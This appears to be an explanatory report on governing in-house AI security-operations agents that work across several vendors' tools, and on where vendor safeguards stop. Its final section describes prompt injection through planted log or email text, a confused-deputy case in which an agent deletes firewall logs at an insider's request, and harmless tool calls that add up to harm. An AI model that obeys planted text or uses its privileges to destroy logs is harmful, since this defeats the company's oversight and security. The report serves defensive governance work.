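# Governing in-house AI agents that work across several vendors' security tools

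## What an in-house security agent is and why companies build them

An in-house security agent is an AI program that a company assembles and runs itself to help defend its own computer systems. It reads an alert from one supplier's product, looks for evidence in others, and may then act through another, for instance by disabling an employee's account. Each supplier tests and limits its own product, but usually no one outside the company has tested the combination. Governing such an agent means deciding what it may do on its own, recording what it did, checking its judgments, and settling who is responsible when it makes a wrong one.

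### The security operations center and its tools

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds. The SANS Institute (2025), a security training organization, used its yearly survey to derive a baseline SOC, which has ten full-time staff and operates around the clock. That SOC's core work is triage (deciding which alerts deserve attention), threat detection and incident response. Most of this work starts with an automated alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that alerts from endpoint software trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, automated alerts from security information and event management (SIEM) systems at 78%, and evidence that analysts find by hunting for threats themselves at 63%.

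The SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from all the other systems and raises alerts from them. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software monitors laptops and servers and can isolate one from the network. The identity system stores accounts, checks logins and controls what each account can open, and an administrator can disable an account there. The ticketing system records each case and who owns it. The team talks in chat, and often uses it to ask an employee whether a strange login was theirs. Many SOCs also run SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) playbooks, which are automated workflows with fixed steps written in advance.

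These products seldom share a query language or an interface. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that an analyst with a new alert used to switch between five or six tools, and that a simple investigation could take hours (Anthropic, 2026).

### One alert, worked by an agent

A rule in the SIEM raises an "impossible travel" alert when an account signs in from two places too far apart for one person to have traveled between them in time. For example, an employee's account might sign in from Lyon at 9:02 and from Singapore, 10,000 kilometers away, at 9:40. The employee may just be using a VPN, a service that routes a person's traffic through another country, but it's also possible that someone in Singapore has the employee's password or a stolen login session.

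A large language model (LLM) cannot look into this alone, because all it produces is text. Without tools, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes it, the model suggests a list of steps and the user becomes its hands. An agent is a model inside a loop that an ordinary program runs. The program gives the model its instructions, the alert and a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes back a request for one tool. The program makes the call, adds the result to the text and returns the whole to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes with a verdict. For the travel alert the loop might run like this:

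1. The alert arrives from the SIEM with the account name, the two network addresses and the times.
2. The agent queries the EDR: is the employee's laptop online, and has anything odd run on it?
3. The agent queries the identity system: did the Singapore login come from a known device, and did it pass a second check such as a code on a phone?
4. It opens a ticket with the evidence and a provisional verdict.
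5. It posts a message to the team's chat channel.
6. It may disable the account.

The order of these steps isn't fixed in advance. If the EDR shows that the laptop is in Lyon and its VPN runs through Singapore, the model may go straight to the ticket. The queries only read data, and a colleague can correct a bad ticket in a minute. Disabling the account can do more harm because it locks out a real person, who may have been about to run the payroll. The model can also make the opposite mistake, judging the login harmless and closing the alert while an intruder controls the account. Users don't call the help desk about a missed attack like this as they would about a locked account.

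Somebody has to write a connection before an agent can call a product, and each pairing of agent and product used to need its own. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which an agent finds and calls outside tools and data sources. The product's maker or anybody else can put an MCP server in front of the product. The server publishes a list of tools, and the agent calls one by sending a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release notes for the July 2026 version put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Automated installs inflate such counts, so they are a poor guide to how many agents do real work.

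In MCP, the program that runs the agent, called the host, opens a separate client for each server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification leaves complicated orchestration to the host, while each server operates independently and has a narrow job. The EDR's server therefore need not receive the SIEM's results or any notice that the agent will call the identity system next. This is important for governance because the whole sequence comes together only in the host, which for an in-house agent is the company's own program.

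A second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), connects agents to other agents. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists Microsoft, AWS and Google among the platforms that have built in A2A. In the travel example, the company's agent might send the laptop question to the EDR vendor's agent and wait for a reply. The reply would not show how the vendor's agent produced it. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not describe what a vendor agent calls inside its own process.

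### Which agents count as in-house

An in-house security agent is a system in which a model chooses the steps, and the company using it has chosen the model, instructions, tools and permissions. By contrast, a supplier designs, tests and sells a vendor agent for a stated task, usually inside the supplier's own product. Many real systems fall between the two.

| Case | Who chooses the model and instructions | Who chooses the tools and permissions | In-house agent? |
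|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR playbook with one AI summary step | Company, for one step | Company, fixed in advance | No, because it is not an agent |
| Custom agent on one vendor's platform, using only that vendor's tools | Company, from the vendor's menu | Company, within the vendor's limits | Yes, the mildest kind |
| Company's own service calling a model API across four vendors' products | Company | Company | Yes, the clear case |
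| Vendor agent with a customer-written connector | Vendor | Vendor, plus the customer's addition | No, but the addition is the customer's to govern |
| Analyst running a coding agent on personal credentials | Analyst | Analyst, by default | Not by the letter, though the company should treat it as one |

The playbook does not count as an agent because its author fixed every step and the model only writes a paragraph for a person to read. That classification is less certain if a later step depends on the paragraph, for example by closing the ticket whenever the summary contains the word "benign". The model then influences an action without choosing a tool. *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, by Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino, describes a similar borderline case at Databricks, a data-platform company. Some alerts get a single model call that returns "escalate",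 "monitor" or "close", and others get the full tool-calling loop. On a strict reading, no agent handles the first group, but a wrong "close" does the same damage in either group.

Some companies build custom agents on a single vendor's platform. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, sells a workspace where customers build agents by describing them in plain language. CrowdStrike's *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC* names an insurer, a regional health system and a German municipality among the builders. The customer writes the instructions and picks a model from OpenAI, NVIDIA or Anthropic. CrowdStrike supplies version control, role-based policies, spending caps and a record of each agent's decisions. Because CrowdStrike built both the platform and the tools, it at least has the chance to test them together. The platform also accepts custom connections to outside systems,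 and an agent that uses them is close to the clear case of an in-house agent working across several vendors' tools. Elastic is unusual because it is both builder and vendor, and its security team runs its triage agents entirely on Elastic's own software.

A vendor's agent is still a vendor agent after a customer adds a connector, because the vendor still controls the model and the core instructions. But the vendor tested the agent without that connector. If the customer adds a tool that can disable accounts, the vendor's tests don't cover how the agent uses it.

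Coding agents are hard to classify. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes and runs commands on the user's machine, and connecting one to security tools is not unusual. *The teams building their own agentic SOC already wrote the spec* (Luft, 2026) advertises a standard way to link Claude Code to a live security environment. When an analyst connects one, the company has chosen nothing, but the agent can do whatever the analyst can do, under the analyst's name. A definition based on the company's choices excludes this agent, which is a weakness because the company bears every consequence. It makes sense to count it as an in-house agent that did not go through approval.

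### Who builds them, and for what reasons

In Asplund's *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, the unnamed security chief of a Fortune 500 company describes a setup that closely matches the clear case. Of the sources here, the security chief has the least commercial interest in promoting agents. The team connected Splunk (a SIEM), Jira (ticketing) and the code repositories GitHub and Bitbucket to OpenAI's models through their API, the interface by which one program calls another. The agents take first-line alerts and use past cases to pick out duplicates and false positives. People approve every recommended action and every closure. The company puts an agent through the same security, licensing and legal review whether it builds or buys it, and looks more closely at the agent's permissions.

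The chief wanted an agent because the security organization has too much work to do by hand. Wrong decisions are the main worry, well ahead of data exposure or downtime. When Asplund asked what an agent might do alone within a year, the chief named closing false positives and duplicates. An attack would be missed in these tasks, even though they sound harmless. In the travel example, closing the alert leaves the intruder logged in.

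Salesforce, the business-software company, says it built its security agent, SATA, to handle the scale of its security work. Its security team protects 80,000 employees and handles several hundred alerts a day. Levi argues in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that a traditional security operations center cannot grow as fast as the acquisitions, cloud changes and new AI tools it has to watch. SATA works out which data it needs, and the company's existing orchestration workflows fetch only that data, because raw logs were often too large to retrieve whole. Several agents review the same case, and people handle cases with low confidence scores. Salesforce still plans to add response actions, which Levi hopes will help cut the time to contain an incident by 20%.

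SATA agreed with human analysts on about 95% of historical cases. Levi does not give the share of those cases that were benign, which is needed to judge this result. If 95% were benign, an agent that closed every case as benign would also score 95%.

Anthropic built its own agent mostly so that it could use internal context that an outside security platform would not normally have. The system, CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), makes a first pass over every alert before a person sees it and lets analysts query the logs in ordinary English. When it investigates a strange configuration change, for example, it can find the chat thread in which a team planned the maintenance. Anthropic reports that false positives fell from roughly one alert in three to 7%. Over 30 days CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, which the company estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. That is about four minutes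 a call, a believable figure for someone switching between consoles. The company acknowledges that it is still working out how often CLUE misses something an analyst would have caught. The fall in false positives doesn't measure this, because an agent that dismissed alerts too readily could produce the same fall.

Databricks wanted to review alerts that nobody had time for. Its first attempt put all the relevant data into one prompt and asked a model to decide which alerts to escalate, and the model escalated half of them. The team then built 17 agents, one for each source of alerts, and gave them a shared agent that looks up whether an address or file is known to be malicious. Fixed rules dismiss between 30% and 95% of alerts, depending on the source, before any model runs. The system escalated 3.2% of more than 18,000 low-severity alerts, or fewer than 600. The escalated alerts were about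 ten times as likely to be real as those already rated medium or high.

That last comparison is the most impressive number in any of these accounts. The claim of 6,500 analyst hours saved in the first month deserves more caution. Shapton and colleagues say that low-severity alerts used to go largely uninvestigated, so analysts would never have worked most of those hours. The analysts' corrections also came only from alerts that the agents escalated, and a review of the alerts the agents closed was still only planned.

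Such reports converge less on a single architecture than Luft suggests. Anthropic's team found that Claude often did well when given a goal and some latitude, taking useful paths that a playbook would not have prescribed. The team welcomes that the same alert may be investigated differently on different days. Databricks found that tightly scoped, step-by-step instructions consistently beat broad ones, and that open-ended instructions raised the false positive rate. The tasks may explain the difference, since open investigation is unlike bulk sorting, but neither company reports comparing the two approaches on the same alerts.

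All three companies also have a commercial interest in these accounts, because Anthropic sells the model, Databricks the data platform and Salesforce AI agents for business. Outside the technology industry, CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health company, built agents that investigate suspected phishing emails across 200,000 employees, according to Databricks' *Phishing Triage at Scale*, though this too is a supplier writing about its customer.

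Practitioners have two further motives for building their own agents. The first is control. Pettit (2026), in *Why Security Teams are Becoming Builders of Agentic AI, not just Buyers*, argues that off-the-shelf agents often lack adequate controls and knowledge of the business, and that builders can add strict lists of permitted tools and tighter approval gates, though they have to write these themselves. The second is that trying out an agent has become quicker and easier. Anthropic's team had a proof of concept in a day, with Claude Code doing much of the programming, although the whole platform took several months.

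### How common building is

Nobody has a good count of in-house agents. In the 2026 SANS survey, Crowley found that 79% of the 444 respondents use AI or machine learning in the SOC. Only 36% of respondents have made it part of a defined workflow, and 43% use it outside one. That 43% presumably includes the analyst with a personal coding agent and many people who paste log lines into a chatbot.

For their tools, 38% use vendor products as they are, 31% customize existing tools and 20% build their own. The last group covers AI or machine-learning capabilities that teams build with frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which engineers mainly use to make and train models. A team like the Fortune 500 chief's, which connects a finished model to its tools, might well not count itself in that 20%.

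*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It is a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells an AI SOC product. Of those surveyed, 40% run AI in the SOC, and 72% of that group, or around 72 organizations, have tried to build LLM-based or other AI tooling for it in-house. "Tried to build" covers anything from a weekend script to a system like CLUE. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so their figures shouldn't be averaged, but both show that building in-house is not rare.

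### The case for buying instead

The argument against building is mainly about upkeep. Barros (2025), in *The Siren Song of DIY AI SOC*, recalls the companies that once assembled their own SIEMs from free data tools. Many got a first version working, but then the engineers who understood it left, costs rose, and the companies bought commercial products after all. Luft says an agent that touches live systems needs somebody on call, a new evaluation whenever the model changes, and retuning as alert sources change. Dropzone AI's *Anthropic's Claude-Powered SOC* adds that Anthropic is a poor example for others to follow, because few security teams have its AI expertise or as much control over their own stack.

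These writers all work for companies that sell the alternative. Barros is a product manager at Prophet Security, Luft co-founded the security platform LimaCharlie, and Dropzone AI sells a ready-made AI analyst. Their arguments may still be right. The upkeep argument in particular seems right, because an internal tool can stay in use after the person who built it has left the company.

Kohgadai reports that 46% of the teams that tried to build have since retired the result, replaced it with a commercial product or never got it into production. The survey summary doesn't include a matching figure for bought products that customers abandoned, so the 46% can't show whether building fails more often than buying. Kohgadai also finds that building brought no speed advantage, since 73% of builders cut investigation time by a quarter or more, against 72% of all AI users. But builders make up nearly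 three-quarters of the AI users in the sample, so the two figures mostly describe the same respondents.

Buying is also uncertain. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) notes that the research firm Gartner now places AI SOC agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", and that many vendors give compelling but oversimplified demonstrations. Crowley, whose publisher sells training but takes sponsorship for the survey, gives more useful advice. Crowley suggests that most SOCs should begin with vendor tools that fill a documented gap and measure the results, then customize, and build only where they can justify it.

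Box, the cloud storage company, decides separately for each component whether to build or buy. Luft reports that its security chief, Heather Gaylor, buys a tool only if the vendor does the job materially better than her team could, or offers something her team could not build with AI coding tools in a couple of weeks. After nearly a year of work, Box's AI triages about 38% of first-line alerts. But Box will never build its own identity provider or password manager. Even a company committed to building its own agent therefore needs that agent to check and disable accounts through another company's product, within the limits that company set.

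## What vendor safeguards cover and where they stop

A vendor safeguard is any test, filter, permission limit or contractual promise that a supplier attaches to its model, platform or tool. Several apply when an in-house agent investigates the impossible-travel alert. The model's provider screens the request for signs of misuse, the platform that hosts the agent may filter the text, and the EDR and the identity system each check whether the agent's credential permits the call. All of these checks can work as intended and the agent can still close an alert that a real intruder caused.

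### Four layers of safeguard

The model provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, sets usage rules, filters traffic for misuse and tests each model before release. Its cybersecurity tests measure what the model could do for an attacker. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026), which means that with suitable tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no person directing each step. These tests show a security team how dangerous the model could be, but not how often it would mistake a stolen login session for an employee on a VPN. The provider can't phone the employee to check, and its filters can use only the text they receive: the customer's instructions, the alert and whatever tool results the agent's program passes along.

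The seller of a finished agent can test much more, because it has fixed the task, the instructions and all the tools except any that a customer adds. It can run the agent on past alerts and count the mistakes. Nobody else outside the customer's company can test the agent's judgment about attacks. An in-house agent has no seller, so only the company itself can do this testing.

Platforms for building agents usually come with filters, permission settings and test tools. Microsoft Foundry, for example, includes a tool that simulates attacks on a developer's agent. According to Microsoft (2025), the tool tests whether the agent leaks sensitive data, takes prohibited or high-risk actions, or strays from its task. Which actions are prohibited depends on the agent's purpose, which the vendor doesn't know in advance, so the developer has to define them and run the test.

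Each tool connector has its own safeguards. Microsoft describes the MCP server for Sentinel, its SIEM, separately and treats it as a distinct application. Agents that Microsoft did not build can also use the server. For example, Microsoft explains how to connect OpenAI's ChatGPT through OAuth, a standard method for giving a program limited access to an account. A connector can check that the caller has a valid credential that covers the query, but it doesn't have access to the rest of the agent's sequence of calls.

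### What Microsoft promises for its own agents

Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, comes with ready-made agents. Microsoft published answers about six of them during their preview. Three sort alerts about phishing, data loss and insider risk. The others prepare groups of devices for patching, write a weekly threat briefing and draft changes to access policy.

The product and research team behind each agent evaluated it, with customers contributing use cases, and Microsoft ran a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In answer to a question about which metrics it used to measure performance, Microsoft named none. It states that the agents suit only the tasks it designed them for, don't support plugins, and take no irreversible actions. The patching agent prepares the group but never applies a patch. An administrator sets each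 agent's permissions and decides who may give it feedback, because stored feedback affects its later verdicts. Microsoft told customers to review the agents' decisions before acting on them.

Some of this has since changed. The phishing agent is now called the Security Alert Triage Agent. Microsoft says its phishing triage is generally available, while its triage of more than fifty types of cloud alert and three types of identity alert, which do not include impossible travel, is in preview. For identity alerts, the agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, so it could close an alert but not disable the account. The ban on plugins no longer applies generally. Microsoft's newer overview of the agents describes plugins as a way to extend them to non-Microsoft services and public websites, although the triage agent automatically switches on only three plugins, all of them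 Microsoft's. Microsoft now lists a separate application card for its Security Copilot agents, and a buyer should check the preview answers against that card before relying on them.

The promise that actions can be undone also covers less than it seems to. When the triage agent decides that an alert is a false positive, it labels it as one and resolves it. An analyst can easily reopen the alert, but that doesn't undo anything an intruder did in the meantime.

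Most of the vendor commitments change when a company builds its own agent, whether inside Security Copilot or as a separate service that calls a model's API.

| Microsoft's commitment for its own agents | Custom agent inside Security Copilot | Company's own service calling a model API |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft evaluated and red-teamed the agent | Lost; the company tests it | Lost; the company tests it |
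| The agent suits one stated task | The company defines the task | The company defines the task |
| No action that can't be undone | Holds only if the company leaves out such tools | Holds only if the company leaves out such tools |
| Role-based permissions | Kept, with settings the company chooses | Each tool keeps its own; the company must fit them together |
| A dedicated agent identity | Not available as of May 2026 | The company must create one |
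| Control over who changes the agent's memory | The company must govern the platform's feedback memory | The company must build it |
| Filters on model input and output | Probably kept, since the agent runs inside the product | Depends on where the company gets the model |

Permissions still apply to custom agents because software enforces them whoever wrote the agent. But custom agents don't get the work that Microsoft's staff put into the company's own agents, where they picked a narrow task, left out dangerous tools and tried to break the result. The customer's developers choose a custom agent's tools, triggers and instructions. Microsoft's role settings let a single person with the "owner" role build an agent, test it and publish it to a whole workspace. A company that wants a second person to check the agent has to add that rule itself.

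Security Copilot's content filters may do less than a security team expects. Microsoft's application card for the product lists filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus optional ones for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injection (text planted in data that an agent then follows as an instruction). The harmful-content filters run in "annotation mode", so they presumably label text without blocking it, since analysts have to read threatening emails. Microsoft also says it meets the safety requirements for its Azure OpenAI service on behalf of Security Copilot customers. A company that calls Azure OpenAI from its own code would have to meet them itself.

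### How a deployment choice moves a safeguard

Whether an agent has a given safeguard can depend on where the company runs it. Google Cloud's reference design for a custom SOC agent shows how this happens. An analyst asks the system to investigate a case. A coordinating agent, the "SOC manager", divides the work between an agent that gathers the alert details and affected machines and another that researches known attackers. The agents reach Google's SIEM through an MCP server that Google runs, and they reach other vendors' products, such as an EDR or a tool that finds cloud misconfigurations, through MCP servers that those vendors manage.

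Google's filter for this design is Model Armor, which screens text for prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and harmful content. If the agent runs on Google's managed runtime, used with the Gemini Enterprise chat assistant, Model Armor is built in and automatically screens what passes between users and the agent. If it runs on Cloud Run, a more general service for hosting programs, the developers have to connect Model Armor themselves through its API. Google says the agent's composition is the same either way. If developers using Cloud Run forget to connect Model Armor, or put it off until after launch, the agent will still answer questions and investigate cases, so a demonstration wouldn't reveal that the filter is missing.

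Google describes its built-in automatic screening as covering interactions between users and agents, but a SOC agent gets most of its text from tools. This text includes log entries, file names and the bodies of suspicious emails, any of which an attacker may have written. Google addresses this with a separate product, Agent Gateway, which can inspect tool traffic and refuse any connection that no policy allows. Google recommends the gateway along with human approval and a separate identity for each agent. A company that assumes the built-in screening is complete could leave text from tools unscreened, which is the text an attacker can most easily plant.

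This filtering does not check the quality of the investigation. In Google's design, the SOC manager agent compares the findings with a runbook, a written procedure for that kind of case. It sends the other agents back for more until the findings pass or it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Either way, it then writes the report and saves new memories for later investigations. The company has to make sure that the runbook covers the right questions, and it should probably mark reports from investigations that stopped at the limit.

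Cloud companies use a shared responsibility model to show which tasks fall to the provider and which to the customer. Microsoft divides an AI system into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use it. The division of tasks between provider and customer depends on whether the customer buys finished software (software as a service, or SaaS), a platform to build on (PaaS) or computing infrastructure (IaaS).

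| What the customer buys | Microsoft's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| SaaS, such as Security Copilot | The model, the application, its plugins and its safety systems | Who uses it, for what, and with which data |
| PaaS, such as Azure OpenAI | The platform and its built-in filters, plus a share of model design, tuning and integration | The rest of that share, plus a safety system for the application |
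| IaaS, with the customer's own model | The infrastructure | The model, the data and the application |

The SaaS and PaaS rows draw on an assurance document in which Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the "full application stack" of its finished AI products, including plugin governance. Microsoft leaves infrastructure customers responsible for the security of models, data and applications. The application safety system in the PaaS row is the most demanding item for an in-house agent. It has to inspect the material that goes into the model's instructions and every exchange with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications. Microsoft sells a content-safety service that can do part of this, but the customer has to integrate it into the agent.

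A custom agent inside Security Copilot doesn't fit the table well. The customer has bought finished software, so the table assigns plugins and safety systems to Microsoft, but the customer also chose the tools and wrote the instructions, as a platform customer would. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, uses a finer division of five layers, again split by SaaS, PaaS and IaaS.

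A chart like Microsoft's covers two parties, but the travel agent involves at least five, and adding layers doesn't fix that. The company may get its model as a platform service from one supplier, and its SIEM, EDR and identity system as finished software from three others. Each supplier can draw an accurate chart of its own product, but none of those charts would cover a task such as checking that a SIEM alert justifies locking an account in the identity system. That task falls to the company because only the company has contracts with all four suppliers.

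Microsoft advises customers to start with SaaS, move to a platform only when SaaS can't meet a need, and leave custom models to organizations with deep expertise. Microsoft sells SaaS, so this advice suits its commercial interests. The advice is also consistent with the table, since the customer has more to do with each step away from SaaS.

### Does a vendor's validation carry over?

The case against relying on suppliers' tests can be put in three lines:

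1. A supplier validates a safeguard for a given task, set of tools and kind of data.
2. An in-house agent changes at least one of these.
3. Therefore the supplier's validation does not carry over to the in-house agent.

The safeguard might work well in its new setting, but nobody has shown that it does, and the company can't cite the supplier's tests as evidence.

The first premise is well supported where a safeguard depends on how a model behaves. Microsoft evaluated Security Copilot with its filters and other safety components in place, so the results describe the model and those components together. Google advises developers to clean up the technical definitions of their tools, because a model can misread them and make the wrong calls. Adding a badly described tool can therefore change what an agent does even if its instructions stay the same. Instructions can have a similar effect, as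 the Databricks team saw when broad ones raised its false positive rate.

Permission limits work even on an agent the vendor has never tested, because they don't depend on the agent's judgment. If the identity system gives an agent read-only access, the agent can't disable an account, whatever its task or underlying model. A company can rely on such limits one product at a time, but permissions that are each reasonable may still allow something harmful in combination.

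Some good behavior may be part of the model and go wherever the model goes. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with OpenAI's outer filters on and 2.0% with them off, a setting available to approved defenders. Nearly all the refusals remained without the filters, which suggests that they come from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

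This is evidence of transfer, but of a narrow kind. OpenAI changed the filter but kept the requests the same. It did not give the model new tools or a log file containing an attacker's instructions. The test also counts refusals of requests for help with attacks, while a SOC most needs to know how often the model will dismiss a real attack. A company can reasonably assume that a model that refuses to write a login bypass in one program will usually refuse in another, but it can't infer from this how well the model sorts alerts.

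The second premise is almost always true, which makes the argument too strong. An agent with new instructions has a new task, so the premise covers even the mildest custom agent. In a sense it also covers a vendor agent, because every customer's data differs from the data the vendor tested on. Taken strictly, the argument would make Microsoft's evaluation worthless to Microsoft's customers. But an evaluation loses relevance gradually as the setting moves away from the tested one. A customer who runs the triage agent on phishing reports, with Microsoft's tools and permissions, has stayed close to that setting. Customers can also report bad results to Microsoft, which can then correct the product for all of them. An in-house agent that works across four vendors' products has new instructions, tools and data, and only one customer is there to notice its mistakes.

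### Control layers that reach across vendors

Some vendors now offer controls for agents they did not build. Microsoft Agent 365, a service for listing and governing all of a company's agents, became generally available on May 1, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). At the same time, Microsoft opened a preview that brings in agents from the rival platforms AWS Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft says administrators can also act on those agents where the other platform supports it, beginning with deletion, but SecurityBrief Asia described even basic controls, such as starting, stopping and deleting agents, as still to come. At launch, therefore, Agent 365 mainly listed agents on other clouds and at most let administrators delete them.

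An inventory is still useful, since a company can't govern an agent it doesn't know about. The Agent 365 preview also detects local agents on company devices, which could reveal that an analyst has connected a coding agent to security tools. It can include agents that run on the company's own servers too, but a developer has to add a software kit to connect them (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft planned a further preview for June 2026, with policy-based controls and the ability to block agents while they run.

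Gateways do more, because they sit between an agent and its tools and can block a call before it happens. Google's Agent Gateway can start from a policy of denying everything, so that the travel agent could reach only the EDR and the ticketing system until someone adds a rule. But an agent can bypass the gateway if a developer has left an old access key in the agent's code and the identity system still accepts that key.

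The closest thing to a check on behavior is task adherence, a preview feature in Microsoft's Foundry platform. Microsoft says it compares the user's request with the agent's instructions, planned tool calls and response to judge whether the agent is keeping to its assigned task. It might well catch a triage agent that suddenly tried to read the finance director's mailbox. An attack that the agent misses is harder to catch. If the task is to close false positives, an agent that misreads the evidence and closes a real alert has still followed its instructions.

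Vendor controls no longer stop at the vendor's own agents, so a company that builds agents to work across several products should use a gateway if it can. The gateway gives it a place to enforce rules, but the company still has to decide what those rules are and check whether the agent is closing the right alerts.

### When a provider's filters block defenders

Safeguards can also fail by being too strict, because defensive and offensive security work look alike in text. An analyst who asks what a piece of malware does may use the same words as someone who wants to improve it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that the leading models had been refusing many defenders at high rates. OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Its 1.5% figure doesn't measure this problem because the test consists of advanced offensive requests.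 OpenAI gives no rate for ordinary investigations.

Anthropic's filters block two kinds of activity by default. As Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains, they stop work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and customers can't apply to lift that block through the company's *Cyber Verification Program*. They also stop risky work that defenders sometimes need, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove it is real. Security teams can apply for access to this work through the program, which Anthropic reorganized into three tiers in October 2026.

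Sorting alerts needs no approval. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers security operations, incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability checks. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it within two days. Red Team Access is for authorized attacks on a company's own or a client's systems and allows up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

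A triage agent could move from alert sorting into malware analysis in the middle of a case. For example, the travel alert might lead it to the employee's laptop, where it finds an unfamiliar script and asks the model what the script steals. The filter may block that request, and Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still be blocked even after approval. A person would rephrase the question or ask a colleague, but the agent's program has only the rules that someone wrote for it. If it treats a refusal as "nothing found", it could miss an attack. It is safer for the program to send every refused case to a person.

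Defense Access has conditions that affect how a company builds the agent:

- Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, with an exception for organizations that already hold an exemption. The retained material may include whatever alert data the agent sends.
- Until December 15, 2026, a company can use API keys that expire within seven days. After that the tier allows no static or long-lived keys, so an unattended agent needs a different kind of credential.
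- Approval covers work on the company's own systems. A firm that defends its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service.
- On Amazon Bedrock, only organizations with a data retention exemption can use the program for now, so a company that chose Bedrock for other reasons may find the tier closed to it.
- Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it finds activity that violates its policies.

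OpenAI has a similar scheme, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples from May of what the models would and wouldn't do. When asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework, the default model either triggered a warning or offered safer help such as detection rules. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined to run the exploit against a live address, but the specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, agreed to.

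In August, OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer cyber filters from general-purpose models. It covers incident response, investigations and malware analysis, so it is the relevant tier for most SOC agents. Daybreak Red adds the specialist models for vulnerability research and authorized attacks. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, with local governments, community banks and nonprofits among the intended users.

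Vendors can obtain this access too. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner program that lets approved security companies build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products, and Axios names CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among them. A bought agent may therefore be able to analyze malware while the model refuses the same request from an in-house agent on a standard account. A company comparing the two should apply for access before the trial, because otherwise the results will partly reflect its account status.

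The rules also change with each model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it blocked exploit creation and limited the model to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with more to follow for Daybreak users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If a team upgrades its agent's model for better reasoning, a step that worked before could fail.

Verified access relaxes a provider's safeguards, so the company has to add its own protections. OpenAI states that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from misuse and from the models' own misbehavior. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. A team studying a malware sample can follow that advice, but a SOC agent can't follow it fully because its job is to read the company's live identity system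 and the laptops people are working on. One workable compromise is to have a model with relaxed filters examine suspicious files in isolation and return a short finding, while a model with standard filters handles the live tools. The company would then have two agents to test, and the finding passed between them could still contain text that an attacker wrote.

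## How separately safe tools become unsafe together

Administrators routinely list the files in a folder, encrypt files and delete originals, but doing all three in that order to somebody else's files is a ransomware attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) borrows this example from earlier research to show how harmless tool calls can add up to a harmful action.

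An in-house agent's calls can be safe separately but unsafe together in the same way, because each vendor checks only the calls to its own product. When the agent investigates the impossible-travel alert, no vendor checks whether the employee's phone number should move from the identity system into a ticket that an outsider can read. The investigation doesn't require the agent to move the number there, but an attacker can prompt it to do so by writing text that it reads while investigating.

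### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, an agent follows text planted in its data as if it were an instruction. This works because the model receives the company's instructions, the alert and every tool result as one stream of text. The agent's program can label the parts, and developers train models to give tool results less authority, but nothing inside the model strictly prevents it from treating a sentence in a log as a command. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

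A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. An example appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its Five Eyes counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand and published in May 2026. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete those logs, though the insider does not, and it deletes them.

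In that case, the insider could ask the agent directly, so nobody planted any text. Prompt injection gives a similar opportunity to outsiders, who can't talk to the agent but can write something it will read.

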